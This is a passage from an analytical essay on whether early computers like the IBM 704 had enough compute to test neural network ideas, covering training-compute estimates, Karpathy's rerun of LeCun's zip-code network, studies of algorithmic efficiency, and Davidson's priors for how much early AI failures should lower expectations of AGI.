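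A more serious obstacle is that 16 hours covers only one run with settings that work, and finding them can take many attempts. Hinton and his colleagues gave up on backpropagation in 1981 after a poor first result. Fifty attempts on a 704 would have taken a month of continuous running and cost over $230,000 at the $300 an hour assumed earlier. Someone who had thought of backpropagation in 1960 could have shown that it worked, but could just as easily have tried it a few times and dropped it.

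### Where the machine became the limit

The same division gives the time a 704 would have needed for later systems. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates and ignores memory.

| System | Year | Training compute (operations) | Time on an IBM 704 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neocognitron (image recognition) | 1980 | 2.7 × 10^8 | 6 hours |
| Backpropagation experiments | 1986 | 6.7 × 10^8 | 16 hours |
| NETtalk (pronouncing English text) | 1987 | 2.8 × 10^10 | 27 days |
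| Zip-code network (handwritten digits) | 1989 | 1.5 × 10^12 | 4 years |
| TD-Gammon (backgammon) | 1992 | 1.8 × 10^13 | 48 years |
| LeNet-5 (handwritten characters) | 1998 | 2.8 × 10^12 | 7 years |
| Neural language model, Montreal | 2000 | 6.3 × 10^15 | 17,000 years |
| Graph neural network, Siena | 2008 | 1.6 × 10^9 | 37 hours |
| AlexNet (photographs) | 2012 | 4.7 × 10^17 | 1.2 million years |
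| GPT-3 (language) | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 8 × 10^11 years |
| Grok 4 (language) | 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^15 years |

Epoch AI estimates the training compute of 13 systems from 1986 to 1990, and 12 of them fall within the 3.8 × 10^11 operations that a 704 could perform in a year. Most of the published neural network experiments of the late 1980s thus required few enough operations for a computer of the late 1950s. The leading systems outgrew that limit during the 1990s, and by 2000 they required more operations than a 704 could have performed in any practical length of time.

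The graph neural network learns from data made of points and links, such as the atoms and bonds in a molecule. It appeared almost fifty years after Rosenblatt's simulations but used only about twice as much compute, so a lack of compute can't explain why nobody built one sooner.

These times cover only the final runs of small demonstrations, with the data already prepared. A 704 could have shown that a network with a trained middle layer learns useful features, but it couldn't have trained anything that competed with AlexNet on photographs.

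### The zip-code network, trained again

Yann LeCun and his colleagues trained the zip-code network in 1989 to read handwritten digits, using 7,291 greyscale images of 16 by 16 pixels. It had about 1,000 units and 9,760 adjustable weights, and training took three days on a Sun workstation. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy repeated the experiment in 2022, his laptop finished in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times as fast.

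The original images seem to be lost, so Karpathy shrank MNIST digits to the old size. He also had to guess at parts of the design that the 1989 paper described vaguely. His network misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, while the original had misread 102.

His account contains enough detail to count the operations. One image takes 64,000 multiplications, each followed by an addition, and the corrections take about twice as much work again. The network saw an image 167,693 times, in 23 passes through the training set, which makes

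3 × 128,000 × 167,693 ≈ 6.4 × 10^10 operations.

Epoch AI's figure is 23 times higher, so it may count the 23 passes twice. The lower figure is also more plausible given the hardware. Over three days, it works out to about 250,000 operations per second, while the higher figure would require 5.8 million, several times the speed Moravec gave for a mid-1980s workstation.

If the lower figure is right, a 704 would have needed two months instead of four years, or about four months after allowing for its slow multiplication. The weights, their corrections and the signals between units would have taken about 21,500 words, which would have fit in memory. The images would not have fit, but a tape drive could have read the whole set in about two minutes per pass, with one character per pixel. At the assumed price, training would have cost between $450,000 and $850,000. That is a lot for a machine that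 misreads one digit in 20, but the training was physically possible.

Karpathy then asked how much the techniques of the following 33 years would improve the same small network.

| Version | Test digits misread, out of 2,007 |
|---|---|
| Original network, 1989 | 102 |
| Karpathy's rerun | 82 |
| With a newer way of scoring errors | 87 |
| And a newer rule for updating the weights | 72 |
| And images shifted by up to one pixel | 43 |
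| And dropout, with a simpler output rule | 32 |
| Rerun with 50,000 training images and no new techniques | 54 |
| New techniques and 50,000 training images | 24 |

Dropout randomly switches off some units during training so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. The simpler output rule, which Hinton recommended, made little difference when Karpathy tried it alone.

The new techniques together removed about 60 per cent of the errors. They needed 80 passes instead of 23, or about 3.5 times the compute, but Karpathy found that extra passes alone didn't help the old version much. Adding images removed only about a third of the errors and used about 30 times the compute, because that run made 100 passes through a set seven times as large. A 704 would have needed around seven months for the new techniques and five years for the extra images, not counting the additional time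 for its slow multiplication.

The smaller steps in the table could be luck, since chance can easily shift the count by ten. Karpathy also picked techniques he already knew were good, which people had spent three decades finding on larger machines. Still, shifting an image by one pixel takes hardly any arithmetic, and a researcher in 1960 could have thought of it.

Other modern ideas did not help the small network. Karpathy tried a miniature transformer, the design behind today's language models, with about as many weights and operations as the 1989 network, and it performed worse. He noted that techniques such as layer normalisation matter only in much larger networks, and concluded that a time traveller to 1989 would eventually have needed a bigger computer to improve the results further.

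### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Researchers track progress in algorithmic efficiency by choosing a level of performance and measuring how much less compute later methods need to reach it. One early study found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, show that the measured rate of algorithmic progress can vary about tenfold between an easy performance threshold and a difficult one. Older methods also reach an easy threshold with a little more compute, so the newer ones don't seem to add much.

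A 2024 analysis of hundreds of language models, led by Anson Ho, became the standard reference for their efficiency gains. It estimated that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and that the compute needed for a given result halved every eight months.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, later tried another route. Most tests are useful for only a year or two before models do too well on them, so the team combined scores from 38 tests and 179 models into a single scale of capability. They then related capability C to training compute F:

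C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the gain from more compute and b reflects the quality of the method. The team found k from three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models within a family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same rise from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply it by

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

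every year. The required compute for a fixed capability therefore fell about sixfold a year. This is a rough figure, because the three families gave quite different values of k, and the plausible range runs from no improvement at all to 50-fold. The formula also assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to test this assumption, and the answer for the 1950s depends on it.

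### Gains that need a large computer

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replaced the modern components of a small transformer one at a time with older versions and measured how much more compute the network then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the components each saved less than half the compute. Their savings also overlapped. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the gain from switching from an older type of network to the transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold saving, but the measured total was 7.9-fold.

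The team then added published estimates for three things it hadn't tested, including better data. This brought the total to about 76, but 22,000 is still nearly 300 times as large.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from the transformer. The older LSTM (long short-term memory) network reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. A transformer compares the tokens in a passage with one another directly. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at several sizes, the transformer's advantage grew with compute. It was 7.9-fold at an easily reached level of loss and 29-fold at a harder one. If that trend continues to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which is typical of notable models in 2023, early transformers have a 352-fold advantage. Balancing model size against data by the Chinchilla rule multiplies the gain by 3.7, and the remaining changes multiply it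 by 2.6. The total is about 3,400-fold, much closer to the earlier estimate.

A made-up example shows how an advantage can grow with compute. Suppose an old method's error is proportional to compute to the power −0.08, a new method's error is proportional to compute to the power −0.1, and the two are equally good at 10^14 operations. With 10^18 operations, the new method does as well as the old one does with 10^19, so it needs a tenth of the compute. With 10^10 operations, it does only as well as the old one does with 10^9, so it would look worse on a small computer.

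The large multipliers are extrapolations. The biggest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, and a slight change in the LSTM's slope would considerably change the result at 10^22 operations. The team found little earlier work on how best to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some common assumptions can change efficiency estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

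How much modern methods could have done on the 704 depends heavily on which view is right. If a 22,000-fold saving applied at every scale, a year on the machine using 2023 methods would be equivalent to about 8 × 10^15 operations using 2012 methods, more than Cireşan and colleagues used for their record-setting digit network in 2010. With a 7.9-fold saving, the year would be equivalent to only 3 × 10^12 operations, roughly what LeNet-5 took in 1998.

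Even the 7.9 comes from experiments far too large for the 704. The smallest networks had 1.6 million weights, about 49 times as many as its memory could hold, and the fitted trends begin at 10^16 operations, which would have taken it 26,000 years. Karpathy's miniature transformer is much closer to a size the 704 could have handled, but it performed worse than the simpler design, so someone who had invented the transformer in 1960 would probably have seen nothing special in it.

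Gundlach and colleagues argue that a method whose advantage grows with scale is hard to recognise with little compute. This supports Moravec's claim that a shortage of compute also causes a shortage of good ideas. But some ideas are useful even at small scale. Shifted images and dropout helped a network with fewer than 10,000 weights, and a network with only a handful learned exclusive-or through backpropagation.

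Some of the measured gains came from training data instead of algorithms. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compared changes in model design between GPT-2 and OLMo-2, a recent open model, with changes in public datasets between 2019 and 2025. It attributed most of the progress to the data. The newer datasets draw on far more of the web, and some use a trained classifier to choose the most useful pages, but a researcher in 1960 had no web or classifier to use.

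### Better models without larger training runs

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 is much more capable. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 in its "high" setting scores 2.65. With their average value of k, a developer who wanted that improvement from compute alone would need

e^(0.56 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 28

times as much. The separate values for the three Llama families give anything from 16 to over 100.

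According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the AI news site Transformer, OpenAI had two reasons for not scaling up. First, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that the company had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that a training run of 10^27 operations would tie up at least 200,000 of them. Second, developers had found that they could improve an existing model much more cheaply by training it to reason through problems step by step. Training compute excludes the extra computing these models do while answering, so the comparison somewhat understates how much compute GPT-5 uses.

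In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, from November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports how well the company's models predict the next token in its internal code after pretraining and before any later training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, which means they typically gave the right token a probability of about 37 and 40 per cent. A model with a loss of about 0.76, or 47 per cent, was the first to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics.

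The writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from reasoning. This fits Pachocki's remark that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss. But the loss may look flat partly because of how it was measured. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens in 2024, which can shift the loss per token, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from the measurement.

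The loss fell steeply in 2026. OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, without saying how much each contributed.

Reasoning training clearly improved results without a larger pretraining run, but it needs a model that can already write out useful steps. GPT-4 could do this after about 2.1 × 10^25 operations of training. An IBM 704 would have needed 55 trillion years to perform that many operations, so even full instructions for the training stages after pretraining would have been useless in 1960.

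## How much an early failure should count

Some sceptics think it hardly matters whether the early methods lacked compute, ideas or data. They argue that the problems turned out to be much harder than the researchers had expected, and that a field that has missed its goals for decades will probably miss more of them. If they are right, a long record of failure should lower expectations even when nobody can explain the failures.

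### A record of missed goals

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the best-known early sceptic. In 1965 he wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He saw quick success on simple tasks give way to diminishing returns in game playing, translation, problem solving and pattern recognition. He compared this to the work of the alchemists, who also had encouraging early results but never turned lead into gold.

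In *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) judged Dreyfus's critique largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. But he noticed that Dreyfus often called something impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the symbolic methods of the day. The critique is therefore much weaker evidence about learning methods on larger machines.

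Muehlhauser examined a common argument that people have repeatedly overhyped AI, so today's forecasts are probably too optimistic as well. His findings partly undermine it. Hype about human-level AI peaked only once, between 1956 and 1973. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in a narrow field. A collection of published forecasts of human-level AI had only three from 1971 to 1992. One wave of bad forecasts is weaker evidence that today's forecasts are too optimistic than several independent waves would be.

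Some famous forecasts were also less extreme than their reputation suggests. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the article had other errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, nearly three-quarters expected to wait more than 20 years for a machine with adult human intelligence, and 42 per cent expected to wait more than 50.

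Other forecasters do fit the sceptics' picture. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would take over the hardest scientific problems in about 1978. Over the next eight years his date slipped by 16 years, and by 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in about 1994.

Experts sometimes underestimate progress, though. Levermore (2023) compared recent progress with AI experts' 2016 forecasts and found that text generation and coding had advanced faster than expected, while game playing and robotics had advanced more slowly. Longer-range forecasts are even harder to learn from. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that many are too vague to score, and that forecasters rarely stated how confident they were. The record is a good reason to distrust confidently predicted dates, but we can't use it to work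 out how much to lower the odds.

### Counting failed trials

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to work out how much an early failure should count. He asked when someone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, when the field began, and was told only, each year, what resources were going into AI and that AGI had not arrived.

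The simplest version of his model treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The chance that someone would have given the first trial before it began is the first-trial probability, f. After n failures,

chance that the next trial succeeds = 1 ÷ (n + 1/f).

Davidson's central value for f is 1/300. After 64 years of failure, from 1956 to 2020, the chance for the next year is 1 ÷ (64 + 300) = 1/364. The chance that all of the next 16 years fail too is

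363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 ≈ 95.8 per cent,

because everything between the first numerator and the last denominator cancels. That leaves a 4.2 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. Someone making the same calculation in 1956 would have given the first 16 years 5.1 per cent, so 64 years of failure made little difference.

Failure makes much more difference to someone who expected quick success. The last column of the table is for someone who initially thought there was a 20 per cent chance that AGI is impossible.

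| First-trial probability | Chance for the next year after 64 failures | Chance that AGI is impossible, after 64 failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/66 | 94 |
| 1/10 | 1/74 | 67 |
| 1/100 | 1/164 | 29 |
| 1/300 | 1/364 | 23 |
| 1/1,000 | 1/1,064 | 21 |

Davidson concluded that the failures so far can't justify a very low chance of AGI by 2036. Only someone who thought from the start that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years could arrive at one. He even tried starting the count in 5000 BC, since people have always wanted to automate their work. Technology advanced slowly for most of that time, so he gave the early years less weight, and they added only 139 failed trials. For someone who began at 1/100, this lowered the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9 to 5 per cent.

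The weak point is the choice of f. Davidson looked at comparable efforts, such as 11 ambitious goals that scientists eventually reached, which took a median of 75 years, and famous mathematical conjectures, of which about one in 170 is resolved each year. He called all these arguments fairly weak and favoured a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. In a comment on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to the model, a reader objected that AGI has no clear-cut "first trial", so it makes no sense to give one a probability. Davidson accepted that the trials are a simplification, but argued that the results depend on what someone believes about the total effort AGI will take, and that the trials are a convenient way to express this.

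### Years or compute

Calendar years are a poor measure of effort if progress depends mainly on compute, because a year in which nobody runs a larger experiment tests nothing new. Davidson therefore also tried defining a trial as a 1 per cent increase in the largest amount of compute that anyone had used to develop an AI system. A tenfold increase contains about 231 such trials, since 1.01^231 is roughly 10. The trend in record-setting systems described earlier gives these totals:

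| Period | Growth in the largest training runs | Yearly trials | Compute trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 to 2009 | 7.2 × 10^8 to 3 × 10^14 operations | 49 | about 1,300 |
| 2009 to 2025 | 3 × 10^14 to 5 × 10^26 operations | 16 | about 2,800 |

The years before 2009 make up three-quarters of the yearly trials but less than a third of the compute trials. An average year before 2009 counts for about 27 compute trials, and an average year since then for about 177. The half-century of failure that a sceptic could cite in 2009 spanned less than six orders of magnitude of compute.

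The compute version needs its own first-trial probability. One of Davidson's methods starts from an estimate that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, or 10^24 in the first 30 years of life. He supposed that AGI had an even chance of arriving by the time a training run used 10^24 operations. He started the count at the amount of computing one dollar would have bought in 1956, by his figures about 650,000 operations, or a minute of computing on an IBM 704. Getting from there to 10^24 takes about 4,200 trials, and in this model an even chance of success within that many trials corresponds to a first-trial probability of about 1/4,200.

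By 2020, when training GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23 operations, about 4,100 of those trials had failed, and the chance of success on the next one had halved to about 1/8,300. The early decades count for less here than they do with yearly trials, but the whole record of failure counts for more, because someone who accepted this starting point would have expected an almost even chance of success by 2020.

Davidson also tried starting the count later. If AGI needs as much computation as a brain, and its developers must run it for at least two weeks to find the bugs, they will need at least 10^21 operations. A smaller experiment could not have produced AGI, so its failure is uninformative. Under these assumptions, AlexNet used far too few operations to count (4.7 × 10^17), and so did everything from the 1950s.

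In 2021 Davidson gave a 4 per cent chance of AGI by 2036 with yearly trials, 15 per cent with compute trials, and 8 per cent overall. For his cautious compute forecast, he assumed that the largest training run of 2036 would cost $100 million and that operations would be 100 times cheaper than in 2020. Since GPT-3's developers got about 6.5 × 10^16 operations per dollar, that run would use 6.5 × 10^26 operations. Grok 4 nearly reached that total in 2025, at an estimated 5 × 10^26, because xAI spent almost five times as much as Davidson had assumed. GPT-6 Astra has probably passed it. Developers therefore completed in about six years the compute trials that his cautious forecast had spread over 16.

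People dispute whether those trials failed. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", but Davidson's definition is demanding, and it is far from settled that any model meets it. If none did by the end of 2025, the chance of success in the next trial fell only a little, from 1/364 to 1/369 for yearly trials and from about 1/8,300 to 1/9,000 for compute trials with the brain-based starting point.

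A tally of failures is no longer the best evidence about AGI, because people can now look at what the models do. Davidson deliberately left such evidence out. He said that relying on his method when better evidence exists is like estimating the next iPhone's release date after the company has announced it. The method suits the early decades better, when there was much less to look at.

### A single failed experiment

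A similar calculation works for one method and one task. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the method would succeed with enough compute. If so, suppose the amount it needs is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude from 10^6 to 10^41 operations. The bottom of this range is roughly the compute used in a short session with the Mark I, and the top is Cotra's estimate for evolution. Davidson did a similar calculation for AGI, with a range from 10^21 to 10^41.

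Spreading the probability evenly over orders of magnitude is a choice, but it is better than treating every number of operations as equally likely, which would put 90 per cent of the probability in the last order of magnitude, between 10^40 and 10^41.

An experiment that fails with 10^9 operations rules out three of the 35 orders of magnitude, assuming that the experimenter ran it properly. The share of the range still open, r, is 32/35, or 0.914. The failure doesn't count against the other possibility, that the method never works, because the experiment would have failed in that case too. So

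chance that the method works = 0.5r ÷ (0.5r + 0.5) = r ÷ (1 + r) = 0.914 ÷ 1.914 ≈ 48 per cent.

The failure lowers the chance by only two percentage points. A failure with 10^26 operations would leave 15 of the 35 orders of magnitude untested and lower the chance to 30 per cent.

Someone who thought 1950s machines were nearly big enough would choose a much narrower range, say 10^6 to 10^12. A failure at 10^9 then rules out half the range, so r is 0.5 and the chance drops to 33 per cent. The last column of the table is for a person who starts out undecided and gives the two ranges equal weight.

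| Compute used in the failed experiment | Wide range, 10^6 to 10^41 (%) | Narrow range, 10^6 to 10^12 (%) | Undecided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10^9, a large experiment of the 1950s | 48 | 33 | 41 |
| 3.8 × 10^11, a year on an IBM 704 | 46 | 7 | 31 |
| 10^26, a large modern run | 30 | 0 | 18 |

All three people agree on the result of the experiment and on how to reason from it. They disagree only about how much compute the task might need, as they did before the experiment.

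Experts at the time held both kinds of view. In a 1961 panel discussion that Muehlhauser quotes, Minsky said he doubted that an IBM 704 with a larger memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, but still thought it possible. He was also willing to bet that a 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a human, and John Pierce, a research director at Bell Laboratories, asked him how long the wait would be.

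Claude Shannon, the builder of Theseus, was closer to the wide range. He pointed out in 1963 that the brain has about ten billion neurons, while simulated networks had a few thousand at most, and he expected nothing spectacular from such networks for a decade or two without a breakthrough in knowledge of the brain. But he didn't think size was the only problem, because even with ten billion circuit elements, he wrote, nobody would know how to connect them.

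With the wide range, an early failure should hardly change anyone's estimate of a method's chances. A sceptic who gave the method a 10 per cent chance should lower it to 9, and an enthusiast who gave it 90 should lower it to 89. The machine's small size is a reason to disregard most of the failure, but not to rate the method higher than before the failure.

Repeating a failed experiment adds little, because a hundred attempts at 10^9 operations all test the same three orders of magnitude. Repetition helps only if a single attempt might fail for some incidental reason, as Hinton's first try at backpropagation perhaps did in 1981. Suppose poor settings ruin half of all attempts that use a sound method and enough compute. One failure at 10^9 operations then lowers the chance that the method is sound from 50 to 49 per cent, and further failures at that size cannot lower it below 48. If most of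 the hundred or so perceptron projects that Minsky and Papert mentioned were similar in method and size, their results should count for much less than a hundred separate failures.

### Discounts for different failures

This calculation applies most directly to experiments that missed their goals. If the goal was ambitious, the wide range is reasonable and we should discount most of the failure. In machine translation, for example, an American advisory committee found in 1966 that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none was about to. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the US government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects. The committee was right about the near future, but machines now translate such text routinely, after training on vast amounts of writing.

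The wide range makes no sense for an easy task. An estimate of 10^41 operations would be absurd for learning the AND of two bits, because blind guessing could probably do it in about half a million instructions, or 12 seconds on a 704. If a method still couldn't do it after 10^9 operations, it would have used 2,000 times as much compute as guessing, so a lack of compute couldn't reasonably explain the failure.

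Friedberg's learner did eventually succeed at such tasks, but it lost badly to random search. This result deserves a smaller discount than a missed goal, since both methods ran on the same machine. Some doubt remains, because a method can lose on an easy task and win on a harder one. Suppose a sound learning method would lose this badly one time in five, and an unsound one four times in five. These numbers are only illustrative. Starting from even odds, the chance that the learner was sound is then

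0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 20 per cent.

To get back to 48 per cent, a defender would have to claim that the rate at which sound methods lose to guessing by a factor of 1,000 is more than nine-tenths of the rate for unsound methods, which is hard to believe.

Harder tasks would probably widen the gap between the learner and chance. If the factors multiply, a gap of 1,000 times on one task would become a million times on two at once, though nobody seems to have measured this. The improved version came much closer to chance, but according to Minsky, only because it had become more like guessing.

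An impossibility proof needs no discount for machine size, as long as people apply it only to what it covers. A single threshold unit cannot compute exclusive-or, whether it is trained with 10^9 operations or 10^41. Minsky and Papert's doubts about adding layers were unproved and rested on results from small machines, so they deserved the same heavy discount as other results from those machines.

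When a research programme stalls, the quiet years that follow should count for very little against the method, because a method can't fail if nobody is trying it. Davidson's model therefore doesn't count a year without research as a trial. The same textbook reports that funding for neural network research dwindled to almost nothing after *Perceptrons* appeared in 1969. If so, neural networks produced few good results in the 1970s largely because researchers ran few experiments.

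A failed forecast counts mainly against the forecaster's assumptions about compute. Someone who expected human-level machines by 1980 must have thought that computers would meet the compute requirement by then. When the date passed, they should have moved towards a wider range of estimates for that requirement. The missed date is no evidence against a method that needs 10^20 operations, because no computer in 1980 could have performed that many in a practical length of time.

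### When compute becomes an excuse

These discounts seem to make a lack of compute a better excuse for any failed method. If a method fails at 10^12 operations, its supporters can ask for 10^15, and so on for as long as computers keep improving.

If a supporter of the method commits in advance to a range for the compute it needs, each failure with more compute lowers the chance that the method works. With the wide range, that chance reaches zero at 10^41. But if the supporter extends the range after every failure, the claim can't be tested.

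Even an honestly stated range has little practical use if finishing the test takes 10^41 operations. A better approach is to run the method with several amounts of compute and predict the result for the next. Suppose its error is 50 per cent with 10^6 operations, 40 per cent with 10^7 and 32 per cent with 10^8. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the error by a fifth, so the error at 10^9 should be about 26 per cent. If the measured error is still 32 per cent, the case for more compute is much weaker.

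Researchers in 1960 could have done this, because the three smaller runs together take only 11 per cent as many operations as the run at 10^9, or about two and a half hours on an IBM 704. Minsky and Papert offered this kind of evidence when they remarked that larger machines usually didn't help, but they gave no figures.

Such tests aren't conclusive. An error that has been falling steadily can stop falling, and a method that shows no advantage on small machines may show one on larger ones, as the transformer did. Comparing the method with random search on tasks of several sizes helps with both problems, because it shows whether the method does better or worse relative to random search as the tasks grow.

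How much an early failure should count also depends on whether the whole field's results improve with faster machines. Hanson pointed out to Moravec that if a field is short of knowledge, there is no particular reason for its results to keep pace with its computers. If results improve when researchers get faster machines but no new ideas or data, that would suggest the field was short of computing power rather than knowledge.

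Expert systems come close to such a case. According to a 1984 article in *Fortune*, which Muehlhauser quotes, Minsky and fellow AI researcher Roger Schank argued that these programs relied largely on 20-year-old techniques that had become practical only because computing was cheaper. They meant this as a criticism, and thought truly significant advances would need breakthroughs in programming, but it also shows how better computers can make an old method useful. The example is imperfect because someone also had to supply each program with a specialist's knowledge.

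Friedberg's learner seems to have no evidence of this kind in its favour, so for now its supporters would be relying on the excuse alone.

### Early successes on small problems

Successes on small problems should be discounted similarly. Muehlhauser also quotes a 1982 *Fortune* article that described a "first-step fallacy" in AI, the assumption that success with a simple system is the first step towards a practical, intelligent machine. The computer designer Danny Hillis remembered arriving at MIT's AI laboratory in 1974, when the field seemed to be growing explosively. A few years later, he said, "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that."

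A sound method will nearly always solve a toy problem, but so will many methods that never get any further. Suppose that 95 per cent of sound methods would pass a particular test and so would 80 per cent of unsound ones. (These figures are also made up.) A success then raises the chance that a method is sound from 50 per cent to

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54 per cent.

This evidence is about as weak as the evidence from a failure at 10^9 operations. Neither result shows how the required compute grows with the size of the problem. Suppose one method's running time grows as the cube of the problem's size, and another's doubles with each unit of size. Both may solve a problem of size 10 in a few minutes. For a problem of size 1,000, the cubic method needs a million times more compute, and the doubling method needs about 10^298 times more.

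A problem of size 20, rather than 1,000, is enough to tell the two methods apart. At that size, the cubic method takes eight times as long as it did at size 10, and the doubling method takes about 1,000 times as long. A second test only slightly larger than the first can therefore be more informative than a dozen new demonstrations at the original size.

Success on a hard problem can also mislead if people generalise too far from it. Muehlhauser quotes a 1983 account in which some of the first AI researchers believed that a program that played great chess would have reached the core of human intelligence. Deep Blue's victory in 1997 was excellent evidence about searching through chess moves, but the program couldn't do anything else. Samuel's checkers program looked just as narrow in 1959, but its way of learning returned nearly sixty years later in AlphaGo Zero.
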